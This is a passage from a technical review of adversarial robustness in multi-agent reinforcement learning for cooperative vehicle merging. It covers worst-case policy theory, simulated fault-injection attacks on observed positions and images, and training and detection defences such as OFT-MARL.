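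Suppose the gap is open with probability $p$. Any difference between $x$ and $y$ only helps the adversary, so the best protected policy ignores the label and goes with the same probability $g$ after either one. Its expected score is

$$p(2g-1) - 10(1-p)g = g(12p - 10) - p.$$

This rises with $g$ only if $p$ is above 10/12, or about 83%. The vehicle should always go if $p$ is above that value and always yield if it is below.

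| Policy | Half the gaps open | 90% of gaps open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the label, labels correct | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Follow the label, worst case | −5.5 | −1.9 |
| Always go | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Always yield | −0.5 | −0.9 |

When half the gaps are open, a vehicle protected against the worst case never merges. If the labels are correct, it gives up one point per merge.

The caution comes from the reward as much as from the adversary. If the collision penalty is $c$ points instead of 10, going is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds $c/(c+2)$, which is 98% for a penalty of 100 and 33% for a penalty of 1. With the mild collision penalties that Knox and colleagues found in published reward functions, protecting the return against the worst case could make a vehicle take more risks.

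The best policy also depends on whether errors are attacks or faults. If half the gaps are open and a fault swaps one label in ten at random, following the label scores −0.1 on average, compared with −0.5 for always yielding. Following the label remains better until faults swap more than one label in six, so below that rate a policy built for the worst case is too cautious.

### Several vehicles and several adversaries

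*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to teams. Each vehicle has its own adversary, which gives it an altered version of the whole traffic state, so two vehicles can receive conflicting descriptions of the same road. The true state and the vehicles' actions still determine what happens next, and all vehicles share one reward.

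Their main example has two agents, two states and two actions. In state 1, the agents earn 1 point for choosing the same action, and the game then moves to state 2. In state 2, they earn 1 point for choosing different actions, and the game stays there. A mistake in either state earns nothing, and the next state is state 1. With correct observations and a discount factor of 0.99, the agents can earn a discounted return of 100 from either state. For example, agent 1 can always take the first action, while agent 2 takes the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2. If agent 2 alone observes the two states swapped, the return falls to 0, although agent 1 acts as before.

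The agents can protect themselves by ignoring the labels. If they always choose different actions, they earn 100 from state 2 but 0 from state 1. If they always choose the same action, they earn about 50 from each. As in the merge, no policy is best from every state, because the only way to guarantee 100 from state 2 is to always choose different actions, which earns nothing from state 1.

A common fallback in games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. Han and colleagues argue that an equilibrium that holds in every state need not exist here either. In an ordinary game with several states, one can find an equilibrium for each state separately and combine them. This fails with false observations because a vehicle acts on what it observes, and two true states that need different actions can produce the same observation. Their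 counterexample does not quite work, because if both agents choose at random, neither can change the chance of a match, and this is an equilibrium in every state. The one-step merge does work as a counterexample, because equilibrium requires the vehicle to go after either label when the gap is open and to yield after either label when it is closed.

Han and colleagues therefore propose a less demanding goal, the robust agent policy. It maximises the worst-case return averaged over the starting states:

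$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\chi} \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0),$$

where $\chi$ is the joint policy of the adversaries. They prove that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. In the merge, it is the rule to go only if $p$ is above 10/12. The definition depends on the shared reward. If every vehicle has its own reward, as in the merging study of Nakka and colleagues, each adversary wants something different and there may be no single worst case.

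He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, a paper with several of the same authors, keep the equilibrium. In their robust equilibrium, no vehicle can raise its own return by changing its policy alone, and no adversary can lower its vehicle's return by changing alone, whatever the starting state. Their theorem is that one exists, possibly with random choices, if the discount factor is below 1 and five conditions hold:

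- rewards are bounded;
- the sets of states, vehicle actions and adversary actions are finite;
- transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time;
- in each true state, the adversary's actions correspond one to one with the states it can report;
- all agents have the same reward function.

The one-step merge appears to meet all five conditions. The adversary's two actions, keep and swap, produce different labels, and the reward is trivially shared because there is only one vehicle. Yet the merge has no equilibrium of this kind, so the theorem probably needs a further condition. He et al. interpret the fourth condition as meaning that an adversary without random choices can only permute the states. A fixed permutation would be harmless, since a vehicle could learn to read "open" as "closed" and vice versa. But the condition as written also allows an adversary that always reports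 "closed", which removes all information from the observation.

| | Robust agent policy | Robust equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Han and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| Requirement | best worst-case return, averaged over starting states | nobody gains by changing alone, from any state |
| Rewards | shared | individual by definition, shared in the existence theorem |
| In the one-step merge | go if $p$ > 10/12, otherwise yield | none |

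For a fleet under one operator, the robust agent policy looks like the better target, even leaving existence aside, because an equilibrium only rules out improvements that one vehicle could make alone. In the two-state game, choosing at random is an equilibrium worth 50, while agents that start in state 2 and agree to choose different actions are guaranteed 100. The equilibrium suits vehicles from different owners better, though the existence theorem does not cover their separate rewards.

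### What memory adds

All the policies so far react only to the latest observation. Memory helps because the true state can change less freely from one moment to the next than a false observation can. Suppose the error budget is 6 m per observation and the gap shrinks by a known 4 m every second. An observation of 26 m means that the true gap is between 20 and 32 m, and so between 16 and 28 m a second later. If the next observation is 12 m, the true gap must be between 6 and 18 m. A memoryless policy has to allow for that whole range, but a policy with memory can narrow it to between 16 and 18 m. If the second observation were 8 m instead, it would imply a gap between 2 and 14 m. This does not overlap the range of 16 to 28 m implied by the first observation, so at least one error would have to exceed the budget.

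An adversary can hide its errors by keeping them consistent. If it adds 6 m to every observed gap, a gap that shrinks from 20 to 16 m appears to shrink from 26 to 22 m, and the second observation does not help reveal the error.

Han and colleagues doubt that memory would help much in their two-state game, because an adversary can report the same state every time. They are right if the agents do not know which state they started in. If the agents know they are in state 1, they can agree to choose the same action as each other in the first step and different actions after that, which earns the full 100 whatever states the adversary reports. The memoryless agents that always choose the same action as each other earn about 50 from state 1. A vehicle that starts with a reliable measurement of its neighbours' positions could do something similar by predicting their motion, for as long as they behave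 predictably.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, proved that even a single agent with memory may have no policy that is best from every starting state. The one-step merge is an example, because the agent has nothing to remember at its first decision. They also proved that, for a given distribution of starting states, finite games do have an equilibrium, and that the agent's policy in it is the one with the best worst-case return.

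The adversary can use memory too. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the agent's guaranteed value falls from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gain memory, because the adversary can then fit its false report to the agent's first move. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, memory on both sides helped the agent, raising its value from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 without an adversary. This result required an uncertain starting position, because from the game's standard start the agent could follow a fixed sequence of moves and ignore its observations.

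He and colleagues trained teams of agents with and without a short record of past observations in five simple simulated environments. Teams with this record earned a higher average reward in all five, though the gain was only about 1% (−208 against −210) in a task where agents spread out over several landmarks.

### From small games to traffic

The existence results assume finite sets of states and actions, and the methods that compute exact solutions work only for small ones. Four vehicles, each with 50 possible positions and 10 possible speeds, have about 60 billion joint states. The exact learning method of He and colleagues stores one number per agent for every combination of state, vehicle actions and adversary actions. With five possible accelerations per vehicle and nine possible errors per adversary, it stores about $10^{18}$ numbers. The researchers leave continuous positions and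 speeds to future work.

Memory makes exact solutions even harder to compute. In the randomly generated games of Kaplowitz and colleagues, a ten-step game took 37 minutes to solve on one processor core, and every two further steps multiplied the time by 20 to 30. At that rate, 18 steps, about the length of a merge in the study by Shi and colleagues, would take more than a decade. Games with many equivalent situations are much easier to solve; twelve steps of Freeway, for example, took two seconds. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) presents methods proven to be data-efficient for very large state spaces, but in its games the uncertainty is about how the environment behaves, and observations are correct.

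In practice, researchers replace the exact solution with neural networks and lose the guarantee. Han and colleagues train policy and adversary networks against each other, and they note that this training may not converge. Their method still helped in a toy world where three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Standard MADDPG scored −389 on average with correct observations and −538 against a trained adversary, while their method scored −401 against the same adversary. That adversary had learned by attacking their own agents, so an adversary trained against MADDPG might have lowered MADDPG's score further. Robust training can also lower performance when observations are correct. Under that condition, the method of He and colleagues beat both of its competitors in only one of five toy worlds.

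One theorem does apply to a policy that someone has already trained. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that the loss from the worst adversary is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step. $D$ measures how far a permitted error can change the policy's action probabilities. If an error lowers the probability of going from 0.9 to 0.6 and the only alternative is to yield, $D$ is 0.3. The bound supports training policies to act similarly on similar observations, but it is very loose. For $\gamma = 0.95$ it is $762\,R_{\max} D$, while no two returns can differ by more than $40\,R_{\max}$, so it rules nothing out unless $D$ is below about 5%. For a deterministic policy such as MADDPG's, $D$ jumps to 1 as soon as an error changes the acceleration at all. A small loss is also no proof of good driving, since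 a vehicle that always yields loses nothing to the adversary.

All of these results take the budget as given. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses a fixed limit $\epsilon$ because most related research does. Han and colleagues set their limit to 1.0 and He and colleagues set theirs to 0.5, both in simulations with no real sensors to calibrate these values against. Late messages need a separate model with random delays.

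The error budget largely determines how cautious a protected policy has to be. Suppose a ramp vehicle needs a true gap of 20 m. With errors of up to 6 m, it can be certain of that only if it observes at least 26 m, so an adversary can make it refuse any true gap shorter than 32 m by understating the gap by 6 m. With errors of up to 12 m, that threshold rises to 44 m. On a lane that carries 1,800 vehicles per hour at 25 m/s, the average gap between cars is about 45 m. A fleet protected against errors of 6 m could still merge fairly often, but for one protected against errors of 12 m, even an average gap would barely be long enough.

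## Simulation experiments: how false positions and speeds degrade cooperative driving

The four-vehicle simulations of Shi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much harm false observations do during merging. A test with three vehicles at an intersection adds evidence about vehicles whose own data are correct but whose neighbours are misled.

### Random errors in a four-vehicle merge

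The merge takes place in a modified version of highway-env, an open-source driving simulator. Errors affect only a neighbour's observed relative position and speed. Shi and colleagues set strict headways so that mistakes would have consequences. A vehicle loses 1 point every time step and more for a collision. It earns points for keeping a suitable speed and for completing the merge, with a completion bonus that shrinks over time.

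Plain MADDPG, trained on correct observations with six random seeds, collided in 11.3% of episodes and needed 17.52 steps when the test observations were also correct. That collision rate is high even for a deliberately difficult task. Random errors, drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε, made these policies significantly worse. Other MADDPG policies, trained with random errors throughout, collided in 21.2% of episodes with such errors, almost twice the rate with correct data. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the errors harm policies trained on correct data, because false observations during training also make plain MADDPG's critic less accurate.

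Shi and colleagues traced one of the collisions to a single false position. At step 9, vehicles 1 and 4 were on a collision course, but vehicle 1 received a false position for vehicle 4 that made the situation look safe. Vehicle 1 therefore did not slow down, and the two collided at step 11. They were already too close to the merging point for a late correction to help.

Lin, Nie and Hou (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments*, studied noisy observations in a larger merging scenario with several lanes and human-driven vehicles. Their policy, trained with gradually increasing noise, succeeded in over 70% of cases and did significantly better than MAPPO. The tests covered both clean and noisy conditions, so the success rate does not measure the effect of noise alone.

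### An adversary that learns which errors do harm

Most random errors are harmless. An error of 1 m rarely changes a decision, and a large error about a distant vehicle may not matter either. Shi and colleagues therefore trained an adversary, which they call the fault injection agent, to find errors that do matter. At each step with an error, it works as follows:

1. The simulator randomly picks the vehicle that will receive false data and the neighbour that the data describe.
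2. The adversary's network receives the true observations of all four vehicles and two markers that identify the pair, 88 numbers in total.
3. The network outputs one error for position and one for speed, and the simulator cuts off anything beyond ε.
4. The simulator adds the errors to the true values. The misled vehicle chooses its acceleration from the result, while the other three act on correct data.
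5. The adversary receives minus the sum of the four vehicles' rewards.

The adversary learns by DDPG, the single-agent algorithm behind MADDPG, and has its own critic. It can learn from outcomes alone, without access to the parameters of the vehicles' networks, but it needs the true state of the whole merge. No faulty sensor has this information, so the errors the adversary introduces are likely to be worse than ordinary faults. Choosing the pair at random weakens the adversary, because it cannot concentrate on the vehicle whose mistakes would harm the fleet most.

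Over 1,000 episodes, Shi and colleagues counted 9,708 false observations among 69,456, or one misled vehicle on slightly more than half of all steps. The position errors averaged 9.10 m, about two car lengths. Their mean square was 86.68 m², so their sizes varied by only about 2 m around that average, and the limit ε was at least 9.5 m. The adversary apparently pushed most errors close to this limit. Evenly drawn random errors average half the limit, so some of the adversary's extra damage comes from using larger errors and the rest from choosing their direction.

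### Needless braking and collisions

To measure what the adversary adds, Shi and colleagues took policies that had trained with random errors, stopped their learning and trained an adversary against them. For plain MADDPG, the results were:

| | Random errors | Adversary's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Return | −1.26 | −4.91 |
| Collision rate | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Steps to complete the merge | 17.39 | 18.45 |

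Two fault-tolerant versions showed much the same pattern, with return falling sharply, delay rising by more than one step, and collisions increasing little or not at all.

In two episodes, the adversary causes each kind of harm with the same pair of vehicles by giving vehicle 4 false data about vehicle 2 at step 9. In the first, it shifts vehicle 2 forward and makes it appear faster. Vehicle 4 then seems to have far more headway than it does, and it hits vehicle 2 at step 11. In the second, the adversary shifts vehicle 2 backward and makes it appear slower. Vehicle 4 brakes to avoid a collision that would not have happened, and vehicles 1 and 3 brake in turn. The last of them, vehicle 3, passes the merging point at step 15, far behind vehicle 2.

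The reward encourages the adversary to make the second kind of error. Delayed vehicles lose a point per step and earn a smaller completion bonus and speed reward, and one misled vehicle can delay several others. An error that hides a vehicle causes a crash only if it and the misled vehicle are already on a collision course. Errors that make neighbours seem too close work in many more situations, and they also prevent some crashes, because braking opens gaps. About half of the random errors make a neighbour seem further away than it is, which probably explains why the collision rate was higher with random errors. But the difference is only 2.8 percentage points, and with 1,000 episodes per condition, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

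A further comparison tested one MADDPG policy, the best of six that had trained alongside an adversary, against several sources of error:

| Errors in the test | Return | Collision rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | 13.1% | 17.47 |
| Random | −1.44 | 19.6% | 17.49 |
| From the adversary used in its training | −1.07 | 17.6% | 17.51 |
| From a new adversary trained against it | −5.21 | 21.6% | 18.36 |

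Random errors raised the collision rate by half but hardly changed the number of steps. Unlike a steady bias, they can cancel out from one step to the next, so the fleet loses little time. But a single false observation just before the merging point can still cause a crash. The adversary from training did less damage than random errors because the policy had learned to cope with it. A new adversary reduced the return almost four times as much as random errors did. Testing the policy against the training adversary would therefore have greatly overstated its robustness.

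In this comparison, the new adversary caused slightly more collisions than random errors did. It added roughly one step of delay in both experiments, but it raised collisions in one and lowered them in the other. Neither experiment shows the worst possible collision rate, because Shi and colleagues did not train an adversary specifically to cause collisions.

### One misled vehicle at an intersection

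The merging results are averages for the whole fleet, so they do not show how much of the harm falls on vehicles with correct data. Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) report results for each vehicle separately in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*. They simulated three CAVs crossing a T-junction at the same time in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. Vehicle 1 drives straight on, and vehicles 2 and 3 turn left, crossing each other's paths or vehicle 1's.

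Each vehicle observes the road through a camera. Its network combines a small colour image with five numbers about the vehicle: throttle, steering, speed, distance from the centre of the road, and angle to the road. The adversary has full access to the policy network and makes slight changes to the image only, which cause the vehicle to accelerate and steer wrongly. In the tests it misled either one vehicle or all three at once, with 50 episodes for each case.

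A success in this study means that a vehicle reached its destination. For MAPPO, the success rates were:

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 66% | 78% |
| Vehicle 1 attacked | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Vehicle 2 attacked | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Vehicle 3 attacked | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| All attacked | 40% | 0% | 0% |

When the adversary altered only vehicle 3's image, vehicle 2 reached its destination in 5 of 50 episodes, compared with 33 without an attack. That is almost as bad as an attack on vehicle 2's own camera, which kept it from ever arriving. Across the three single-vehicle attacks, vehicles whose own images had not been altered accounted for 55% of the drop in successful arrivals.

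The damage depends heavily on which vehicle is misled. An attack on vehicle 1 cut the average number of vehicles that arrived from 2.4 to 1.9 out of three, while an attack on vehicle 3 cut it to 0.8. With 50 episodes, the results clearly show that attacking vehicle 3 harmed the other vehicles and that attacking vehicle 2 harmed vehicle 3. Whether attacking vehicle 1 harmed the others is less certain. For example, the fall in vehicle 2's success rate from 66% to 50% could easily be chance.

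Wang and colleagues identify vehicle 2 as the most vulnerable because attacks on it reduced the team's return most. For MAPPO, the return was 136 without an attack, 105 with vehicle 1 attacked, 99 with vehicle 2 attacked and 116 with vehicle 3 attacked. The attack on vehicle 3 reduced the return least, although it stopped the most vehicles from arriving. A vehicle earns up to 1 point at every step for driving at a suitable speed in the middle of the road, but only 20 points for reaching its destination. Vehicle 2 had a higher return when it arrived in 10% of episodes (47.7, with vehicle 3 attacked) than when it arrived in 50% (42.6, with vehicle 1 attacked).

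The study does not divide failures into collisions with other vehicles, collisions with other objects and departures from the lane, so a success rate of 10% does not mean that 90% of episodes ended in a crash between vehicles. Failures probably spread partly through direct collisions, since a crash between two vehicles ends both trips. A wrecked or stationary vehicle may also block the road. One failure did not automatically end the episode for every vehicle, since vehicle 1 still arrived in 80% of episodes when vehicle 2 never did.

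These results apply only partly to merging. The errors are in images, so they cannot be expressed in metres or compared with the 9 m errors at the merge. The vehicles also steer, whereas those in the four-vehicle merge control only their acceleration, so a misled vehicle at a junction can leave its lane and hit something without any failure of cooperation. The result most likely to hold for merging is that wrong data also harm vehicles whose own data are correct, and that the harm depends on whose data are wrong.

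### Limiting the damage to neighbours

Wang and colleagues compared MAPPO with their own method, R-CCMARL, in which all vehicles share one policy and send each other features that their networks extract from camera images. Sharing features can help a vehicle account for traffic outside its view, but it also gives errors a second way to spread, because a neighbour may receive false features as well as having to react to strange driving. The experiments do not separate these two effects.

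R-CCMARL adds an estimate of collision risk to training. For each pair of vehicles, it predicts when each of them would be inside the area where their paths cross if they kept their present speed and direction. The risk is the time that both would spend there together, divided by the time from the first arrival to the last departure. If one vehicle would be there from 2 to 4 s from now and the other from 3 to 5 s, the risk is 1/3. For several neighbours, the risks combine as

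$$P_{\text{total}} = 1 - \prod_j (1 - P_j),$$

so neighbours with risks of 1/3 and 1/5 give a total of 0.47. A separate network learns to predict future risk, much as a critic predicts future reward, and training favours actions that lower it. The method also calculates how much each vehicle adds to the total risk. As printed, the formula rewards a vehicle for adding risk, which is presumably a sign error.

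Two further elements deal with false observations. A penalty, based on the bound by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, discourages the policy from giving different action probabilities for the correct and the altered image. A constraint keeps the predicted safety above a threshold, or pushes it back up if it falls below. A simpler "risk-only" version includes the risk estimate but neither of these elements, and is never trained on altered images.

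The second test was a four-way intersection with seven other vehicles under the simulator's autopilot. Here the comparison was with ERNIE, an earlier method that also trains policies to react little to small changes in their observations. Wang and colleagues gave it the same network as their own method. Averaged over the three vehicles, the success rates were:

| | MAPPO, T-junction | Risk-only, T-junction | R-CCMARL, T-junction | ERNIE, four-way | R-CCMARL, four-way |
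|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81% | 97% | 98% | 74% | 79% |
| One attacked: the other two | 50% | 76% | 93% | 58% | 67% |
| One attacked: that vehicle | 30% | 62% | 89% | 58% | 62% |
| All attacked | 13% | 52% | 84% | 24% | 52% |

At the T-junction, the risk estimate alone limited the damage. When vehicle 2 was attacked, it arrived in only 24% of episodes in the risk-only version, but vehicle 3 arrived in 78%, compared with 40% under MAPPO. A policy trained to avoid possible collisions apparently leaves room for a neighbour that behaves strangely, even if it has never met a misled neighbour before. The full method protected the attacked vehicle as well. Without an attack, both versions also did much better than MAPPO, so some of their advantage comes from better driving in general.

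Traffic made the defence less effective. At the four-way intersection, R-CCMARL's success rate fell from 79% to 52% when the adversary misled all three vehicles, and its return fell by about two thirds. With ERNIE, misleading a single vehicle harmed its neighbours as much as the vehicle itself. R-CCMARL clearly outperforms ERNIE when all vehicles are misled, but when only one is, the differences for individual vehicles are at most 20 percentage points and could often be due to chance.

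Some of the published figures are doubtful. ERNIE has a success rate of 81% for vehicle 1, which is impossible with 50 episodes, and its success rates are identical for attacks on vehicle 1 and on vehicle 2. Three of R-CCMARL's risk values for the four-way intersection repeat those for the T-junction. The risk totals are also a poor measure of safety, because they add up over an episode and stop growing when a vehicle stops. Under ERNIE, vehicle 1's total fell from 7.31 without an attack to 0.01 with all vehicles attacked, even though its success rate fell to 30%.

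### How errors spread between vehicles

False positions and speeds degrade cooperative driving partly because vehicles can cooperate only if their decisions are compatible. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compatible decisions require a consistent understanding of the situation, and errors do the most harm when they make agents disagree. The paper's example is a computer game in which a team has to attack the same enemy at the same time, and a false observation makes one player choose a different target.

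In a merge, the vehicles have to agree on who goes first. Suppose vehicle A is 40 m from the merging point and vehicle B, on the other road, is 44 m from it. They travel at the same speed and have learned that the closer one goes first. An error of 6 m in one vehicle's observation of the other is enough to reverse the order:

| Who receives a false position | A's decision | B's decision | Result |
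|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | go | yield | A passes first |
| A, which observes B 6 m too far forward | yield | yield | both slow down |
| B, which observes A 6 m too far back | go | go | conflict |
| Both | yield | go | B passes first |

When both errors occur at once, the vehicles agree again and merge safely in the opposite order, so one false observation is worse than two in this case. A fault that affects all vehicles in the same way, such as a roadside unit that reports B's position wrongly to both, may therefore do less harm than a fault in one receiver. However, this applies only to the order of passing, and agreement does not prevent a collision if the false positions also hide the true gap.

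Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the damage grows with the number of misled agents. Their agents train with a reward for the task and a separate safety cost, which has to stay below a limit. They proved that false observations for $m$ agents on one step can raise the expected safety cost by at most

$$2 m^2 \epsilon L c \left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

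Here $L$ measures how strongly an observation error changes an agent's action probabilities, $c$ limits how much one agent can affect the cost, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The bound grows with the square of the number of misled agents because more of them make a change in behaviour more likely and can also do more damage when it happens. Misleading two vehicles instead of one therefore quadruples the bound, while doubling the size of the errors doubles it.

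The measured damage grew more slowly than this. In a simulated task in which six agents control a pair of robot hands, one type of policy had a safety cost of 7.2 without errors. Errors chosen to raise the cost increased it almost in proportion to the number of misled agents, by 6.0 with one, 11.6 with two and 19.1 with three. For another type of policy, the increase levelled off after two agents (40, 60 and 64). These results are consistent with the bound, which only sets a maximum, but they don't suggest that misleading three vehicles would do nine times the damage of misleading one.

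In the same task, false observations could raise the safety cost without lowering the reward. Policies trained with a version of MAPPO that includes safety limits had no safety cost with correct data. When three agents were misled, the cost rose to 21.4 and the reward rose slightly, from 619 to 627. Random errors of the same maximum size left the cost at zero. In the merging task, by contrast, the adversary's false observations made the return collapse but barely changed the collision rate, while random errors did raise it. Much of the difference in how the adversaries affected reward and safety is explained by their aims, since the one at the merge tried to lower the return and the one for the robot hands tried to raise the safety cost. An operator who monitored only how well the fleet completes its merges could miss errors that make driving less safe without lowering the reward.

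Vehicles with correct data can also counteract another vehicle's mistake. If vehicle 4 follows vehicle 2 too closely because of a false position, vehicle 2 can speed up. Zhu and colleagues proved that, close to a safety limit, agents with correct data can cancel a small increase in safety cost if their actions affect that cost. They did not prove that a trained policy will do so. In their test, one of six vehicles at a highway-env intersection was misled, and the others changed their actions more from step to step when the safety cost was higher. Zhu and colleagues interpret these changes as compensation, and their prediction of how the others would compensate matched the changes better than a model without it. Some of the changes could still be part of the disturbance, like the chain of braking vehicles at the merge.

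The tests also show how hard it is to find the worst errors. When two or three agents were misled, the damage peaked at a medium budget and then declined. The damage from the worst possible errors cannot decline as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller error. The adversary must therefore have missed some of the most harmful errors at large budgets.

### Finding the merges most at risk

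In random tests, an error would make little difference in most merges. Testers can instead choose the misled vehicle deliberately. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that searches for the agent whose mistakes matter most and for the most harmful joint action, then gives only that agent a false observation. At the T-junction, success rates depended strongly on which vehicle was misled, so a random choice would have hidden most of the difference between attacking vehicle 1 and attacking vehicle 3. The merging test uses a random choice, so its averages probably understate the harm from an error in the most critical vehicle.

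Another remedy is to choose the starting positions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for situations where cooperation is fragile even with correct observations. Their method, DisQ, applies to agents that each estimate the return from every action. Agents with a shared reward should make similar estimates for the same situation. If one estimates a return of 100 and another estimates 20, at least one of them is wrong, and they may be relying on incompatible plans. DisQ adds up the differences between the estimates of all pairs of agents at the starting position and runs the episode only if the total is unusually high.

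In a game where two separately trained agents have to cover two landmarks without colliding, an episode counted as a failure if its return was as low as the worst 5% of randomly chosen episodes. Among the episodes that DisQ selected from random starting positions, 8.5% were failures. Combining DisQ with a search for bad starting positions raised the share to 20%, compared with 15% for the search alone. However, in one version with three agents and a shared network, DisQ selected fewer failures than random testing did, and in a game where the starting position hardly affects the outcome, it made no difference.

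Gross and colleagues did not test DisQ on driving, and it cannot be applied directly to the usual merging algorithms. MAPPO normally has one critic for all vehicles, so there are no separate estimates to compare. MADDPG has a critic for each vehicle, but each critic evaluates the actions of the whole fleet together. Gross and colleagues suggest comparing the critics' estimates for the same set of actions, but have not tried this. The comparison would also require a shared reward, because vehicles with individual rewards can expect different returns without any misunderstanding.

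When observations are corrupted, disagreement that arises during an episode may be more useful than disagreement at the start. Among the separately trained agents in the landmark game, return estimates diverged beyond the threshold at some point in 82% of failed episodes and 38% of the others. With a shared network, the shares were almost equal (26% and 25%). All of these agents had correct observations. In a merge, a false position could cause the same kind of disagreement, because the misled vehicle would estimate its return for a traffic situation that does not exist.

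## Simulation experiments: training on false observations and detecting them

Researchers protect learned driving policies against false observations mainly by training the policy on such observations until it can handle them, or by adding a component that detects and corrects them. Shi and colleagues combined both in a method called OFT-MARL (observational fault-tolerant MARL). They tested it in the four-vehicle merge with and without the detection component, which gives some idea of how much each part contributes.

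### Detecting errors from the observation history

In OFT-MARL, every vehicle has a second network in front of its policy. This network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which carries a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from one time step to the next. At each step it combines the new observation $\hat o$ with the old hidden state, and learned gates control how much of the old content it keeps. The hidden state can therefore hold a record of how each neighbour has been moving. The network computes two outputs from it:

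$$h' = \mathrm{GRU}(\hat o, h), \qquad \tilde p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_p h' + b_p), \qquad \tilde o = W_o h' + b_o .$$

The first output, $\tilde p$, gives the probability that the data about each neighbour are false. The second, $\tilde o$, estimates the neighbours' true relative positions and speeds. The policy computes the acceleration from both outputs and the raw observation. It can learn to use the raw data when $\tilde p$ is low and the estimate when $\tilde p$ is high.

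The simulator knows which observations are false and what the true values are, so the GRU can learn from examples with known answers. Training minimises

$$\|\tilde p - p\|^2 + \sum_j \|\tilde o_j - o_j\|^2 ,$$

where $p$ is 1 for a neighbour with false data and 0 for the others. Suppose a neighbour is 20 m ahead but appears to be 29 m ahead. If the GRU gives a fault probability of 0.9 and an estimate of 22 m, the first term is 0.01 and the position error adds 4. The formula gives both terms the same weight, so the units of position affect whether training concentrates on detecting faults or on correcting them.

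### Training the fleet and its adversary together

The adversary is the fault injection agent that Shi and colleagues also used against finished policies. In OFT-MARL it learns at the same time as the vehicles:

1. If the simulator triggers a fault, the adversary chooses the error. Otherwise, all observations stay correct.
2. Each vehicle's GRU computes fault probabilities and estimates, and the policy chooses an acceleration.
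3. The algorithm stores the true and false observations, the hidden states, the actions and the rewards. It keeps a separate store of the steps with faults for the adversary.
4. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws a batch from each store. It updates the GRU, the vehicles' critics and their shared policy, and then the adversary.

The critics receive the true observations of all vehicles, although the policy has to act on false ones. In plain MADDPG with errors in training, the critics receive the false observations too. The critic then cannot distinguish a true gap of 29 m from a gap of 20 m that appears to be 29 m, so it learns an average of two very different outcomes. A critic with true data can learn that braking was right at 20 m, even though the vehicle could observe only the false 29 m.

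The critic of vehicle $i$ learns to match the target

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(o', a'_1, \dots, a'_N).$$

Here $o'$ contains the true observations at the next step, but $a'$ contains the actions the vehicles would choose from the false observations. The critic therefore estimates the return of a fleet that will keep receiving false observations. Amato's warning about critics that receive the true state but not the agents' histories applies to this design, which does little to train vehicles to check doubtful data.

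### How much training and detection contribute

OFT-MARL collided in 12.5% of episodes when tested with the adversary, compared with 22.9% for plain MADDPG, which had also trained with an adversary. A version of OFT-MARL that had no GRU but still gave the critics true data collided in 15.1%. So about three quarters of the improvement came from the change in training, and the rest came from detection with the GRU.

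The three versions compare differently in other tests. The table shows their collision rates. The first three rows apparently average over six random seeds, while the last three show only the best policy of each version.

| Errors in training | Errors in the test | Policies | Plain MADDPG | Critics with true data | Critics with true data, plus GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Same adversary | six seeds | 22.9% | 15.1% | 12.5% |
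| Random | Random | six seeds | 21.2% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Random | New adversary | six seeds | 18.4% | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| Adversary | None | best seed | 13.1% | 10.1% | 2.4% |
| Adversary | Random | best seed | 19.6% | 19.0% | 10.4% |
| Adversary | New adversary | best seed | 21.6% | 15.2% | 10.1% |

Over six seeds, giving the critics true data lowered the collision rate by 7 to 8 percentage points each time. The GRU lowered it by a further 2.6 and 1.5 points in two tests and raised it by 2.7 points in the third. If each figure comes from 1,000 episodes, each of the GRU differences could be due to chance.

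Among the best policies, the GRU version did much better than the other two, even when there were no errors to detect. Random errors added about as many collisions for it as for the others. Its advantage may be partly luck, since each figure describes a single trained policy. Memory could also help with correct data, because the vehicles differ in how hard they accelerate and one observation does not show this. However, the policy receives only the GRU's probabilities and estimates, so little of this information about acceleration may reach it.

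### How close to fault-free performance

Shi and colleagues conclude that OFT-MARL nearly matches a fleet without faults, and the average collision rates and step counts fit this. Standard MADDPG, trained and tested on correct data, collided in 11.3% of episodes and needed 17.52 steps, while OFT-MARL with errors collided in 12.5% and needed 17.60. Chance could easily explain the 1.2-point difference in collision rate. Return recovered less completely, with averages of 0.30 for the fault-free fleet, −2.36 for plain MADDPG with errors and −0.38 for OFT-MARL with errors. OFT-MARL therefore recovered about three quarters of the lost return.

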